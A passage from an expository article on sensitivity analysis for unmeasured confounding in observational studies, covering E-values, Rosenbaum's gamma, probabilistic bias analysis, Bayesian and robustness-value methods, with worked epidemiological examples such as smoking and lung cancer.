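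The rest of the proof covers exposures that do affect the outcome. The risks across the confounder's categories may then follow different patterns in exposed and unexposed people, but RR_UD is the larger of the two groups' ratios, so neither pattern can distort the observed risk ratio by more than a factor of B. The true risk ratio must therefore be at least the observed one divided by B.

Several confounders count as one confounder whose categories are all their possible combinations. This makes the result very general, but it also makes large values of RR_UD easier to reach. For example, VanderWeele and colleagues think it quite plausible that an old, poor and frail person in a country at war is five times as likely to die as a young, rich and healthy person in a safe one. They advise researchers who lack data on so many important confounders to look for a better study. This advice is sensible,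 but it doesn't help someone reading a published study.

Continuous confounders raise a similar problem, because their extreme values can determine RR_EU and RR_UD even when those values are very rare. In an example constructed by VanderWeele and colleagues, RR_EU is infinite and RR_UD is about 56, so the bound is almost useless. But dividing the confounder into five groups and adjusting for those brings the estimate within 1% of the truth. With the grouped confounder, the two risk ratios are only 2.2 and 1.6, which give a bounding factor of about 1.2, compared with an actual distortion of 1.05. For a continuous confounder, it is therefore more useful to compare broad groups, such as the top and bottom fifths, than the most extreme individuals.

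### What "without assumptions" means

Ding and VanderWeele make no assumptions about the number or kind of confounders, or about whether there is interaction. In every case, if confounding alone produced a risk ratio of 3, then RR_EU and RR_UD must be large enough to make B at least 3.

A researcher who instead says that the confounder's links are 4 and 2, and that confounding could therefore reduce the result by a factor of at most 1.6, is assuming those two values. Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge this, and also that interpreting the corrected ratio as a causal effect requires the usual assumptions of causal inference. They add that their formula deals only with confounding, so errors from misdiagnosis or poor selection of participants may remain. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) uses the term *assumption-lean*, which is more accurate.

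Ding and VanderWeele were wrong that a confounder can always be constructed that makes the true risk ratio as low as the bound. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, found exceptions where both exposure and outcome are very common. Suppose 90% of people are exposed, and 99% of exposed and 90% of unexposed people have the outcome, a risk ratio of 1.1. If the confounder's associations with exposure and outcome are both tenfold, the bound allows a true ratio as low as 0.21. But the data alone rule out a ratio below 0.9. At least 89% of the population would have the outcome if everyone were exposed, because 89% are exposed and already have it, and at most 99% would have it if nobody were exposed.

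Sjölander also proved that this problem never affects the E-value. When the bound on the true risk ratio is 1, a true ratio of 1 is always possible.

### From two numbers to one

VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value to address a common complaint about sensitivity analysis, that investigators can choose whichever confounder makes their result look robust. Another remedy is to print a large table of values for the confounder's links to the exposure and the outcome. The E-value is simpler because investigators calculate it from the study's risk ratio without choosing any values themselves.

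To derive it, set both links equal to E and find the value at which B equals the observed risk ratio, RR:

RR = E² / (2E − 1)

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic's other solution, with a minus sign before the square root, is ruled out because it is less than 1 for any RR above 1, and neither link can be less than 1 by definition. For a risk ratio of 1.33, the E-value is 1.33 + √(1.33 × 0.33), or about 2, which matches the factor that doubled the risk and was twice as common among exposed people.

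B increases with each link. If both links were weaker than the E-value, B would therefore be smaller than RR, and the confounder could not explain the association. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger, but neither can be as low as RR itself. (The "e-value" that statisticians use in hypothesis testing, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis, is a different quantity.)

### Formula feeding and infant deaths

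VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the method with a 1987 case-control study in Brazil by Cesar Victora and colleagues. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as those fed only breast milk. The study adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for smoking. Mothers who smoke may be less likely to breastfeed, and smoke may harm an infant's lungs.

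The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) = 3.9 + 3.36, or about 7.3. The paper gives 7.2 in the text and 7.26 on a graph. An unmeasured confounder could explain away the estimate if it was 7.3 times as common among formula-fed infants and multiplied the risk of death by 7.3, beyond what Victora's group had already adjusted for.

The estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. Over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the interval closer to 1. Here it is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3. A confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 3 each could therefore be enough to make the interval include 1, which means no effect. If the interval already includes 1, this second E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed.

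The table shows other combinations that would be just strong enough.

| Confounder multiplies the risk of death by | Times as common among formula-fed infants, to explain the estimate (3.9) | Times as common, to explain the lower limit (1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible | 9.0 |
| 3 | impossible | 3.0 |
| 4 | 117 | 2.5 |
| 7.3 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

VanderWeele and Ding suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of respiratory death by at most 4 and is at most twice as common among mothers who don't breastfeed, for example 40% against 20%. The bounding factor is 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. Dividing the estimate and both ends of its interval by 1.6 gives a risk ratio of 2.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.4, so confounding by smoking of this strength could not explain away the result.

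Even this correction is too large for the percentages in the example. If 40% and 20% of mothers smoked, the equation for A gives a distortion of 1.4, which would leave a risk ratio of 2.8. The distortion would reach 1.6 only if every mother who used formula smoked, along with half of those who breastfed. VanderWeele and colleagues say that the calculation is particularly conservative when the confounder is rare, and that researchers should perhaps avoid the E-value when they know this is the case.

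VanderWeele and Ding conclude that the evidence for causation "looks reasonably strong". That is fair if the concern is confounding by the mother's smoking. But a newborn too weak to suckle would be more likely to be given formula and more likely to die, and adjusting for birth weight might remove only part of that difference. Risk ratios of 3 are easier to imagine for an infant's frailty than for its mother's smoking. The E-value gives the strength a confounder would need, but readers have to use their own knowledge of infants to judge whether such a confounder exists.

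### The confounder behind a ninefold ratio

For the ninefold risk of lung cancer in smokers, the E-value is 9 + √(9 × 8), or about 17.5. A hidden factor that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 17.5 could produce the ninefold ratio by itself in the extreme case where every smoker has it and only 5.7% of non-smokers do. If half of smokers had the factor, and it were still 17.5 times as common among them as among non-smokers, it would produce a ratio of only 6.3. To produce a ratio of nine, it would have to multiply the risk by 34.

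Wen-Chung Lee's threshold, given as 34 in the last section, uses an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio for the factor's link with smoking. The factor carried by half of the smokers is 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, but its odds are 34 times as high. Lee's threshold is always 1 less than twice the E-value, so the two results agree, and the higher number doesn't mean stronger evidence.

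The American Cancer Society's data give a risk ratio of 10.73, with a confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that a genotype's links to smoking and to lung cancer would both have to reach 20.95 to explain the estimate, or 15.52 to explain the lower limit. By either set of figures, a genotype that explained the whole association would need links about twice as strong as the 1959 inequality suggested.

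### Protective effects and other measures

If an exposure appears to protect people, the risk ratio is below 1, and the researcher takes its inverse before applying the formula. A risk ratio of 0.5 therefore has the same E-value as a risk ratio of 2, which is 3.4. In this case, RR_EU measures how much less common a category of the confounder is among exposed people. In the Brazilian study, the E-value is the same whether infant formula is described as raising risk by a factor of 3.9 or breast milk as lowering it by the same factor.

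Many studies report a measure other than the risk ratio. VanderWeele and Ding give a conversion for each of the usual measures, and *Website and R Package for Computing E-Values* (Mathur, Ding and colleagues, 2018) provides free software for calculating the E-values.

| Reported result | Number to use as RR |
|---|---|
| Odds ratio or hazard ratio, if fewer than about 15% have the outcome | The ratio itself |
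| Odds ratio (OR), if the outcome is more common | √OR |
| Hazard ratio (HR), if the outcome is more common | (1 − 0.5^√HR) / (1 − 0.5^√(1/HR)) |
| Ratio of rates or of average counts | The ratio itself |
| Difference of d standard deviations in a continuous outcome | e^(0.91 × d) |
| Risk difference | Risk among exposed people divided by risk among unexposed people |

The square root is needed because odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when the outcome is common. If 70% of one group and 30% of another have an outcome, the risk ratio is 2.3 but the odds ratio is 5.4, the square of 2.3. One study found an odds ratio of 1.47 for being overweight at age 20 among people whose mothers had stopped breastfeeding before six months. Since being overweight is common, VanderWeele and Ding convert this to a risk ratio of about 1.21, which gives an E-value of 1.7 instead of the 2.3 they would get from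 the unconverted odds ratio.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly the outcome occurs among people who have not yet had it. It also overstates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, though by less. A hazard ratio of 2 then converts to a risk ratio of about 1.6, which lowers the E-value from 3.4 to 2.6.

The conversion for continuous outcomes is the least exact. In a Danish study, men whose mothers had taken the sedative phenobarbital during pregnancy scored 4.77 points lower on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 11.38 points, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. This converts to a risk ratio of 1.46 and an E-value of 2.3, or 1.5 for the confidence limit. The calculation assumes a pass mark on the test, estimates an odds ratio for failing, and takes its square root. The study had no data on the parents' intelligence, and comparing that confounder with the E-value requires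 expressing its effect as a risk ratio for low scores rather than in points.

### Explaining part of an effect

A confounder can matter even if it explains only part of an effect. The E-value for reducing an observed risk ratio to some other value comes from dividing the observed ratio by that value and putting the result into the formula. Dividing the ninefold ratio by a true ratio of 2, for example, gives 4.5, and the E-value is about 8.5. A sceptic who accepted that smoking doubled the risk of lung cancer would therefore still need a strong hidden factor to explain the rest of the observed ratio, but a much weaker one than a sceptic who thought smoking harmless.

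The same calculation works for studies that find little or no effect. One study of antidepressants in pregnancy reported a risk ratio of 1.06 for heart defects in infants, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.22. Since the interval includes 1, the ordinary E-value for the limit is 1. VanderWeele and Ding instead calculate how much confounding could hide a true risk ratio of 1.2, and get an E-value of 1.5. A confounder would need associations of that size with both antidepressant use and heart defects. Such associations are not very strong, so the study offers only limited reassurance. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) extends the E-value to studies designed to show that one treatment is not much worse than another.

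### E-values and p-values

A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the observed one if there were really none. Because it deals with chance rather than confounding, it can rank the same studies in the opposite order from the E-value, as VanderWeele and Ding show with two further studies of breastfeeding.

| | Leukaemia in the child | Ovarian cancer in the mother |
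|---|---|---|
| Ratio for breastfeeding (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.006 |
| E-value for the estimate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| E-value for the limit closer to 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, but a weaker confounder could explain it. VanderWeele and Ding therefore think the evidence of an association is stronger for leukaemia, but the evidence of causation is arguably stronger for ovarian cancer. However, the ovarian cancer study had not adjusted for socioeconomic status, an obvious confounder that could supply some of the confounding needed to explain away the result. As they say, an E-value of 2.5 is more impressive from a study that adjusted for education, income, occupation and wealth than from one that recorded only whether people had been to college.

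The rankings differ mainly because of sample size. If there is any association, researchers can make the p-value as small as they like by recruiting more people, but the E-value for the estimate depends only on the size of the association. A larger sample does raise the E-value for the confidence limit. VanderWeele and colleagues imagine two studies with a risk ratio of 1.18, one with an interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. The E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49. A larger study with the same risk ratio could not raise the E-value for the lower limit above 1.64, the E-value for 1.18 itself.

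Small effects therefore have small E-values, even in excellent studies. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) compares death rates in counties at two levels of exposure, 5 and 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and finds a rate ratio of 1.089, which has an E-value of 1.40. A low E-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Smoking certainly kills people, but its E-value for death from any cause was only 1.9 among the oldest men in the American Cancer Society study, aged 65 to 69. Sjölander calculated that smokers in this group were 1.28 times as likely as non-smokers to die during the follow-up.

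VanderWeele and Ding did not propose a cut-off for a large E-value, because they thought the 0.05 threshold for p-values had done harm. Whether an E-value is large depends on the outcome. Several known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by 5 or 10, but few double the risk of death from all causes, so an E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study of total mortality than in a study of suicide. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends that researchers name the confounders they are worried about and compare the E-value with associations measured in their own or earlier studies.

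Some researchers have adopted a cut-off anyway. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* calls E-values "expected values" and cites 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect. A risk ratio of 1.05 is enough to pass this threshold, since its E-value is 1.28.

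## What do the other methods of sensitivity analysis measure?

A reader can calculate an E-value from the study's risk ratio alone, which is convenient when nobody knows what the hidden confounder is. But researchers often know more. They may suspect a particular factor and have some data on how common it is, or they may have matched people so closely that only certain kinds of bias remain. Other methods of sensitivity analysis use this information, and some also apply where risk ratios don't.

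### Correcting for a named confounder

The oldest method estimates what the risk ratio would have been if the study had recorded a particular factor. It uses the 1959 equation for the apparent risk ratio, A, without assuming that the exposure has no effect. If the exposure itself multiplies everyone's risk by T, the observed risk ratio is T × A. Researchers can calculate A from the factor's prevalence in each group and its effect on risk, then divide the observed ratio by A to get the true ratio, T. In the last section, correcting for mothers' smoking this way reduced the risk ratio for formula feeding from 3.9 to 2.8.

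Geneticists have since found a variant that lets us apply the correction to Fisher's hypothesis. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) uses data from a 1964 study by E. Cuyler Hammond, who co-wrote the 1959 paper. Men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer 9.17 times as often as similar non-smokers (95% confidence interval 5.04 to 18.28). Zhang and Small also cite a 2012 genetic study of a region on chromosome 15 that affects both smoking and lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the risk variant have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. One copy raises the odds by about 30%, according to studies cited in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026).

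The correction also needs the share of each group with each genotype. Suppose, with invented figures, that 48% of smokers have one copy and 16% have two, compared with 46% and 12% of non-smokers. Because the factor has three categories, we average the risk over all three, setting the risk without the variant to 1:

Smokers: 0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 1.7 = 1.256

Non-smokers: 0.42 × 1 + 0.46 × 1.3 + 0.12 × 1.7 = 1.222

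A is 1.256/1.222, or 1.03, so the corrected risk ratio is 8.9, with an interval from 4.9 to 17.8. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the corrected ratio would still be 5.4 (9.17/1.7). Fisher was right that a genotype could affect both smoking and lung cancer, but this one explains very little of the association.

Unlike an E-value, the correction can also raise an estimate. If the genotype shares above were reversed, confounding would have hidden part of the effect of smoking, and the corrected ratio would be 9.4. But the method corrects only for the factors the researcher enters. As Sjölander, Gabriel and Ciocănea-Teodorescu (2022) explain in *Sensitivity analysis for causal effects with generalized linear models*, the researcher has to choose a set of unmeasured confounders and treat it as enough to remove all remaining confounding. Correcting for this gene would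 not answer the objection that a different gene was responsible.

An analyst can also specify the total distortion without naming any confounder. Zhang and Small recommend this to readers who have only a published estimate and its confidence interval. They apply it to a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. Among the bereaved, 31% had been unable to shake off the blues on at least three of the past seven days, compared with 10% of matched people who had come to renew a driving licence. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 to 41 percentage points. For the interval to include zero, unmeasured factors would have to make the bereaved at least 6 points more likely to be depressed even without the crash.

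The researchers included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, and being hit by someone else's car is close to random. So although a bias of 6 points sounds small, Zhang and Small reasonably conclude that it is less plausible here than in a study where people chose their own exposure. The disadvantage of this approach, as Sjölander and colleagues note, is that a total distortion is more abstract than the prevalence and effect of a known factor, so it is harder to say which values are realistic.

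### Rosenbaum's gamma

Hammond's study is also the standard example of the method for matched pairs that Paul Rosenbaum published in 1987. Hammond matched each of 36,975 heavy smokers with a man who had never smoked regularly. The men in each pair were similar in age, race, religion, education, drinking habits, nervous tension, exercise, past illness and several other respects. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. The calculation uses only those 122 pairs, because in the others both men had the same outcome.

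Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. The same 122 men would then have died whoever smoked. If the matching had also removed all confounding, either man in a pair would have been equally likely to be the smoker. We would then expect the man who died to be the smoker in about 61 pairs, and the probability of 110 or more such pairs is practically zero.

Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ) is the largest ratio a hidden factor could create between two apparently similar people's odds of exposure. If gamma is 2, either man's odds of being the smoker in his pair are at most 2 to 1, so his probability lies between one third and two thirds. In general, it lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). Ye and Zhao (2023), in *Lecture 3*, describe this as replacing a fair coin toss within each pair with a biased one.

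Nobody knows which way the coin is biased in each pair, so each gamma gives a range of p-values instead of one. The largest p-value arises if the bias always favours the man who died, making him as likely as possible to be the smoker:

Largest p-value = probability of at least 110 heads in 122 tosses, if each has a probability of Γ/(1 + Γ)

The smallest p-value uses 1/(1 + Γ) instead, and is close to zero for every gamma in the table.

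| Gamma | Highest probability that the man who died is the smoker | Expected number of such pairs, out of 122 | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 61 | below 0.0001 |
| 3 | 75% | 92 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 80% | 98 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 83% | 102 | 0.023 |
| 5.5 | 85% | 103 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 86% | 105 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 88% | 107 | 0.230 |

The finding stops being significant at the 5% level when gamma reaches about 5.47. Lin and colleagues give 5.59, which comes from using a normal approximation instead of the exact binomial probabilities. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) quotes a passage in which Rosenbaum refers to a sixfold increase in the odds of smoking, although the largest p-value is already almost 0.10 when gamma is 6.

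These figures are closely related to the risk ratio and its confidence interval. The smoker died in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12, which gives Hammond's risk ratio of 110/12, or 9.17. If every pair had a bias of 9.17, we would expect the result Hammond found. Gamma is lower because, with only 122 pairs, a somewhat weaker bias could produce the same result by chance. The lower confidence limit of 5.04 is the gamma at which the largest p-value reaches 0.025. For pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, then, gamma adds little to a good confidence interval except an interpretation in terms of bias. It is more useful for outcomes such as blood pressure, where a confidence interval for the difference does not directly measure the odds of exposure.

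Gamma limits only the confounder's link with exposure. The largest p-value therefore assumes the worst about the other link, which is that the man who died always had the hidden factor and the other man never did. Rosenbaum accordingly added that the factor would have to be "a near perfect predictor of lung cancer". For a less perfect predictor, researchers can convert gamma into two links. If a factor multiplies the odds of smoking by Λ and the odds of dying of lung cancer by Δ, then

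Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

According to *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024), a factor that multiplies both odds by 9.9 corresponds to a gamma of 5. To reach 5.47, the factor would have to multiply both odds by nearly 11, or the odds of smoking by 7 and the odds of death by about 24. Both multipliers must be larger than gamma.

Lin and colleagues relax the worst case in another way. They suppose that the hidden factor is a gene variant, and that in each of the 122 pairs the man who died has at most a 90% chance of carrying it and the other man has at least a 10% chance. At these limits, only the man who died is a carrier in 81% of pairs, both men or neither are carriers in 18%, and only the survivor is a carrier in 1%. The variant can help explain the link between smoking and death only in the first group, so it would have to multiply the odds of smoking by 14.45 instead of 5.59. A more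 cautious version, with weaker assumptions about how the factor is distributed, gives 8.84.

Even a difference of 90% against 10% is far larger than geneticists have found. Those percentages correspond to an odds ratio of 81 between the variant and death from lung cancer, while one copy of the real variant has an odds ratio of about 1.3. If half of the survivors carried a variant with an odds ratio of 1.3, so would about 57% of the men who died. Even if the variant determined which man smoked whenever only one of them had it, the man who died would be the smoker in only about 53% of pairs, or 65 out of 122, so no value of gamma would explain Hammond's 110.

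Hasegawa and Small relax a different part of the worst case. Gamma applies to the most biased pair, so a single man whose friends made it certain that he would smoke makes it infinite. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can instead interpret gamma as an average over the pairs. If in a tenth of pairs the bias made smoking certain for the man who died, and in the rest made it 75% likely, the average probability would be 77.5%. That corresponds to a gamma of 3.4, well below the 5.47 needed.

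Their example is a study of 699 Toronto drivers who had been in a collision. The original researchers compared each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with the same driver's use in an earlier ten-minute period. This removes confounding by anything that stays the same about a person, such as temperament. The association remained significant up to a gamma of 5.53 when the comparison period was a week earlier, and up to 2.40 when it was on the driver's busiest phone day of the previous three. Some drivers may not have been on the road during the earlier period and may have used a landline instead, which would make the bias for them almost unlimited. The average bias is therefore much easier to interpret than the maximum in this study.

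### Putting distributions on the bias

A correction for a named confounder uses one value for each prevalence and one for the effect, but researchers are rarely certain of these values. Epidemiologists including Sander Greenland, Timothy Lash and Matthew Fox developed probabilistic bias analysis to account for this uncertainty. The researcher gives each quantity a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates A and divides the observed risk ratio by it. The computer also adds random error of the size implied by the study's confidence interval. After repeating this thousands of times, it reports the median result and the range containing the middle 95% of results.

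A small example doesn't need a computer to draw values at random. The Brazilian study of formula feeding found a risk ratio of 3.9, with an interval from 1.8 to 8.7. We suppose that the hidden confounder is frailty at birth and that 5% of breastfed infants were frail. We also assume that the share of formula-fed infants who were frail is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 30%, and that frailty is equally likely to multiply the risk of death by 3, 5 or 8. These figures for frailty are invented. Combining them gives nine equally likely corrected risk ratios.

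| Frailty multiplies the risk of death by | 10% of formula-fed infants frail | 20% frail | 30% frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Adding the random error to each of the nine gives a median of about 2.7 and a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 6.4. This interval includes uncertainty about frailty and only just excludes a risk ratio of 1, whereas the ordinary interval, which reflected only chance, excluded it comfortably.

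The new interval also stays wide as a study grows, unlike the ordinary one. If Victora's group had recruited a hundred times as many infants, the ordinary interval would have shrunk to a narrow band around 3.9. The new interval would still run from roughly 1.7 to 3.6, because we wouldn't know how many of the infants were frail.

But the interval depends on the distributions we chose. They excluded the possibility that frailty was equally common in both groups, and the possibility that half of the formula-fed infants were frail. We also assumed that the prevalence and the effect of frailty were unrelated, although a broad definition of frailty would make it both more common and less dangerous. The 95% describes what the researcher believes about the bias, whereas in a confidence interval it is a guarantee about repeated studies.

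### How probable is enough confounding?

Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, estimates the probability that confounding is strong enough to explain a result away. In this Bayesian method, the researcher states beliefs before seeing the data as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then uses the data to update it. Costa's model treats the observed risk ratio as the true ratio multiplied by a distortion from confounding and by random error. Under the prior, distortions near 1 are the most likely, and larger ones are progressively less likely. The prior's scale determines how quickly the probabilities fall. At Costa's main scale of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that confounding inflates the risk ratio by a factor of more than 2.7. At the alternative scales of 0.25 and 1, the factors are 1.6 and 7.1.

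Costa applied the model to 11 associations from the dataset behind *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. The strongest association, from a study of environmental health, had an E-value of 4.25, and the probability of enough confounding was about 0.4%. For associations with Alzheimer's disease, whose E-values were between 1.32 and 1.39, the probability was around 50%.

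These probabilities are too low because Costa uses the wrong threshold. The distortion in the model is the factor by which confounding inflates the risk ratio, so a distortion equal to the observed ratio is enough to explain away the whole association. Costa instead requires the distortion to reach the E-value, which measures the confounder's separate links with exposure and outcome and is always larger than the observed ratio. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 2.4. The table gives the prior probability that the distortion exceeds each threshold.

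| Association and threshold | Scale 0.25 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, Costa's threshold (4.25) | almost 0 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Strong, observed risk ratio (2.4) | 0.04% | 8% | 38% |
| Weak, Costa's threshold (1.39) | 19% | 51% | 74% |
| Weak, observed risk ratio (1.09) | 74% | 87% | 93% |

With the correct threshold, the probability for the strong association at the main setting is about 8% instead of 0.4%. The choice of prior matters just as much. Costa writes that conclusions about associations with large E-values remain stable across a wide range of priors, but by this arithmetic a different prior could as easily have given 0.04% or 38% instead of 8%. Someone whose prior gave 0.04% would consider the association secure, but someone whose prior gave 38% would not.

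Collecting more data would not settle the disagreement. Costa acknowledges that data alone cannot separate the true effect from the confounding, because a true ratio of 2.4 without confounding produces the same observations as a true ratio of 1 with a distortion of 2.4. For the strong association, the prior alone gives the 0.4% that Costa reports after updating. The prior also assumes that confounding can only exaggerate a harmful effect, but the genotype example shows that it can also hide one. The method does make people state how much confounding they expect, instead of just calling an E-value large or small. To be useful, though, the prior would have to come from measurements of confounding in similar studies, not from a convenient setting such as 0.5.

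### The robustness value

Many social scientists study outcomes measured on a scale, such as income or political attitudes, and analyse them with linear regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes with the exposure when the measured covariates stay the same. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, developed a counterpart to the E-value for this case. They describe a confounder by two numbers. R²_D is the share it explains of the variation in exposure that the measured covariates leave unexplained. R²_Y is the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that the exposure and the covariates leave unexplained. Sjölander and colleagues consider these shares somewhat more abstract than risk ratios or differences in means, but note that they work for any kind of exposure, including a dose or a number of years.

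The largest bias that such a confounder can cause is

Bias = standard error × √df × √[R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)]

where df is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of people minus the number of quantities that the regression estimates. The robustness value, RV, is the share at which the bias equals the whole estimate if R²_Y and R²_D are equal. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-value, t, so the condition is

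RV² / (1 − RV) = t² / df

If f² stands for t²/df, the solution is

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Cinelli and Hazlett's example comes from Hazlett's survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. Refugees whom attackers had directly injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. Hazlett argued that, within a village, attackers targeted women but otherwise injured people almost indiscriminately. The regression therefore adjusted for village and gender, along with age, occupation and a few other characteristics. A sceptic could still suggest, for instance, that people living near the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and more inclined towards peace.

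The standard error is 0.023 and there are 783 degrees of freedom, so t is 4.18, f² is 0.0224 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder that explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would reduce the estimate to zero. One that explained 7.6% of each would be enough to make the estimate lose statistical significance. A confounder that explained all of the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in injury to reduce the estimate to zero. Like the threshold in Cornfield's inequality, this last figure is the weakest association between the confounder and the exposure that could account for the whole estimate.

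Few people know intuitively whether 13.9% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden confounder with a measured one, which is called benchmarking. They chose gender because it was thought to be the main factor determining who was injured within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes but only 0.9% of the remaining variation in injury, and would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075. If it were three times as strong, the estimate would fall to 0.030 and would no longer be significant, so a sceptic would have to name a confounder about three times as strong as gender.

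### Comparing with what the study measured

Zhang and Small give a simpler version that readers can apply to a published table of regression results. Their example is a study in which women who had lost a brother or sister while growing up had on average 0.52 fewer years of education than other women (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.70). The study didn't record whether the sibling who died had been disabled, which could have affected both the death and the surviving sister's schooling. It did record whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years of education. Zhang and Small argue that if the sibling's disability matters no more than the mother's teenage birth, it cannot explain the whole 0.52-year difference.

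They don't give the reason, but under the 1959 difference equation, the bias from a yes-or-no factor cannot exceed the factor's effect on the outcome. The comparison is therefore very cautious. If disability reduced a surviving sister's outcome by 0.23 years and were 20 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, the bias would be less than 0.05 years.

The comparison becomes less clear when we allow for chance. The effect of a teenage birth could be as large as 0.383 years, which is above the lower limit of 0.344 for a sibling's death. Zhang and Small find "very strong evidence" of an effect if disability matters less than being Catholic, because the interval for being Catholic doesn't overlap the one for a sibling's death. But its upper limit is 0.337, so the gap is less than 0.01 years, or about three days of schooling. A slight change in either estimate would make the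 evidence considerably weaker.

A more general problem with benchmarking is that the omitted confounder may itself distort the association between a measured covariate and the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that simple comparisons of this kind can mislead for that reason, and their formula for a confounder "as strong as gender" is designed to avoid the problem. No formula can help, however, if the study measured nothing important. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 patients similar in age, sex, tumour type and location. They had not adjusted for the stage of the disease. Randomised trials later found that vitamin C had no effect on survival, so it would have been falsely reassuring to assume that no hidden factor was likely to matter more than age or sex.

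| Method | What the researcher enters | What the method returns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for a named confounder | The confounder's prevalence in each group and its effect on the outcome | A corrected risk ratio | The values are right, the effect is the same in both groups, and no other confounding remains |
| Rosenbaum's gamma | Matched pairs and a limit on how much the odds of exposure differ within a pair | A range of p-values, and the gamma at which significance disappears | In the standard version, the confounder may predict the outcome perfectly |
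| Probabilistic bias analysis | A probability distribution for each prevalence and effect | A median estimate and an interval that includes uncertainty about bias | The distributions and any links between them are realistic |
| Costa's Bayesian model | A risk ratio, its standard error, and priors for the true effect and the distortion | The probability that confounding exceeds a threshold | Confounding only inflates the ratio, and the prior is realistic |
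| Robustness value | The t-value and degrees of freedom from a linear regression | The share of remaining variation that a confounder must explain in both exposure and outcome | The linear regression is suitable, and the confounder's two shares are equal |

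## How strong has real confounding turned out to be?

An E-value of 3 should reassure a reader only if hidden confounders are usually weak. Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value’s post-publication peer review*, treats their usual strength as a question about the history of epidemiology. He describes what he calls a nightmarish scenario, in which researchers take an association seriously as possibly causal, then find that confounders nobody had suspected were responsible for it. He asks, "how often has it actually occurred?" and says the fear it arouses might lead one to think it was commonplace.

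To answer this question, we need associations for which somebody later measured the confounding. Geneticists found a gene of the kind Fisher had proposed. Epidemiologists compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people at a time of year when the vaccine could not have been saving lives. A randomised trial tested hormone therapy, which observational studies had credited with preventing heart disease.

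### Fisher's gene

The last section's correction for Fisher's genotype used a genetic variant in 15q25, a region of chromosome 15 that three teams linked to lung cancer in 2008. The region contains genes for receptors that nicotine binds to, so it is a strong candidate for the common cause of smoking and lung cancer that Fisher proposed.

In *A susceptibility locus for lung cancer maps to nicotinic acetylcholine receptor subunit*, Hung, McKay and colleagues (2008) compared about 310,000 genetic markers in 1,926 lung cancer patients and 2,522 other people from six central European countries. They then checked the strongest marker in five further studies. In the combined data, compared with people who had no copies of the risk variant, the odds of lung cancer were 1.21 times as high in people with one copy (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.31) and 1.77 times as high in people with two (1.58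 to 2.00).

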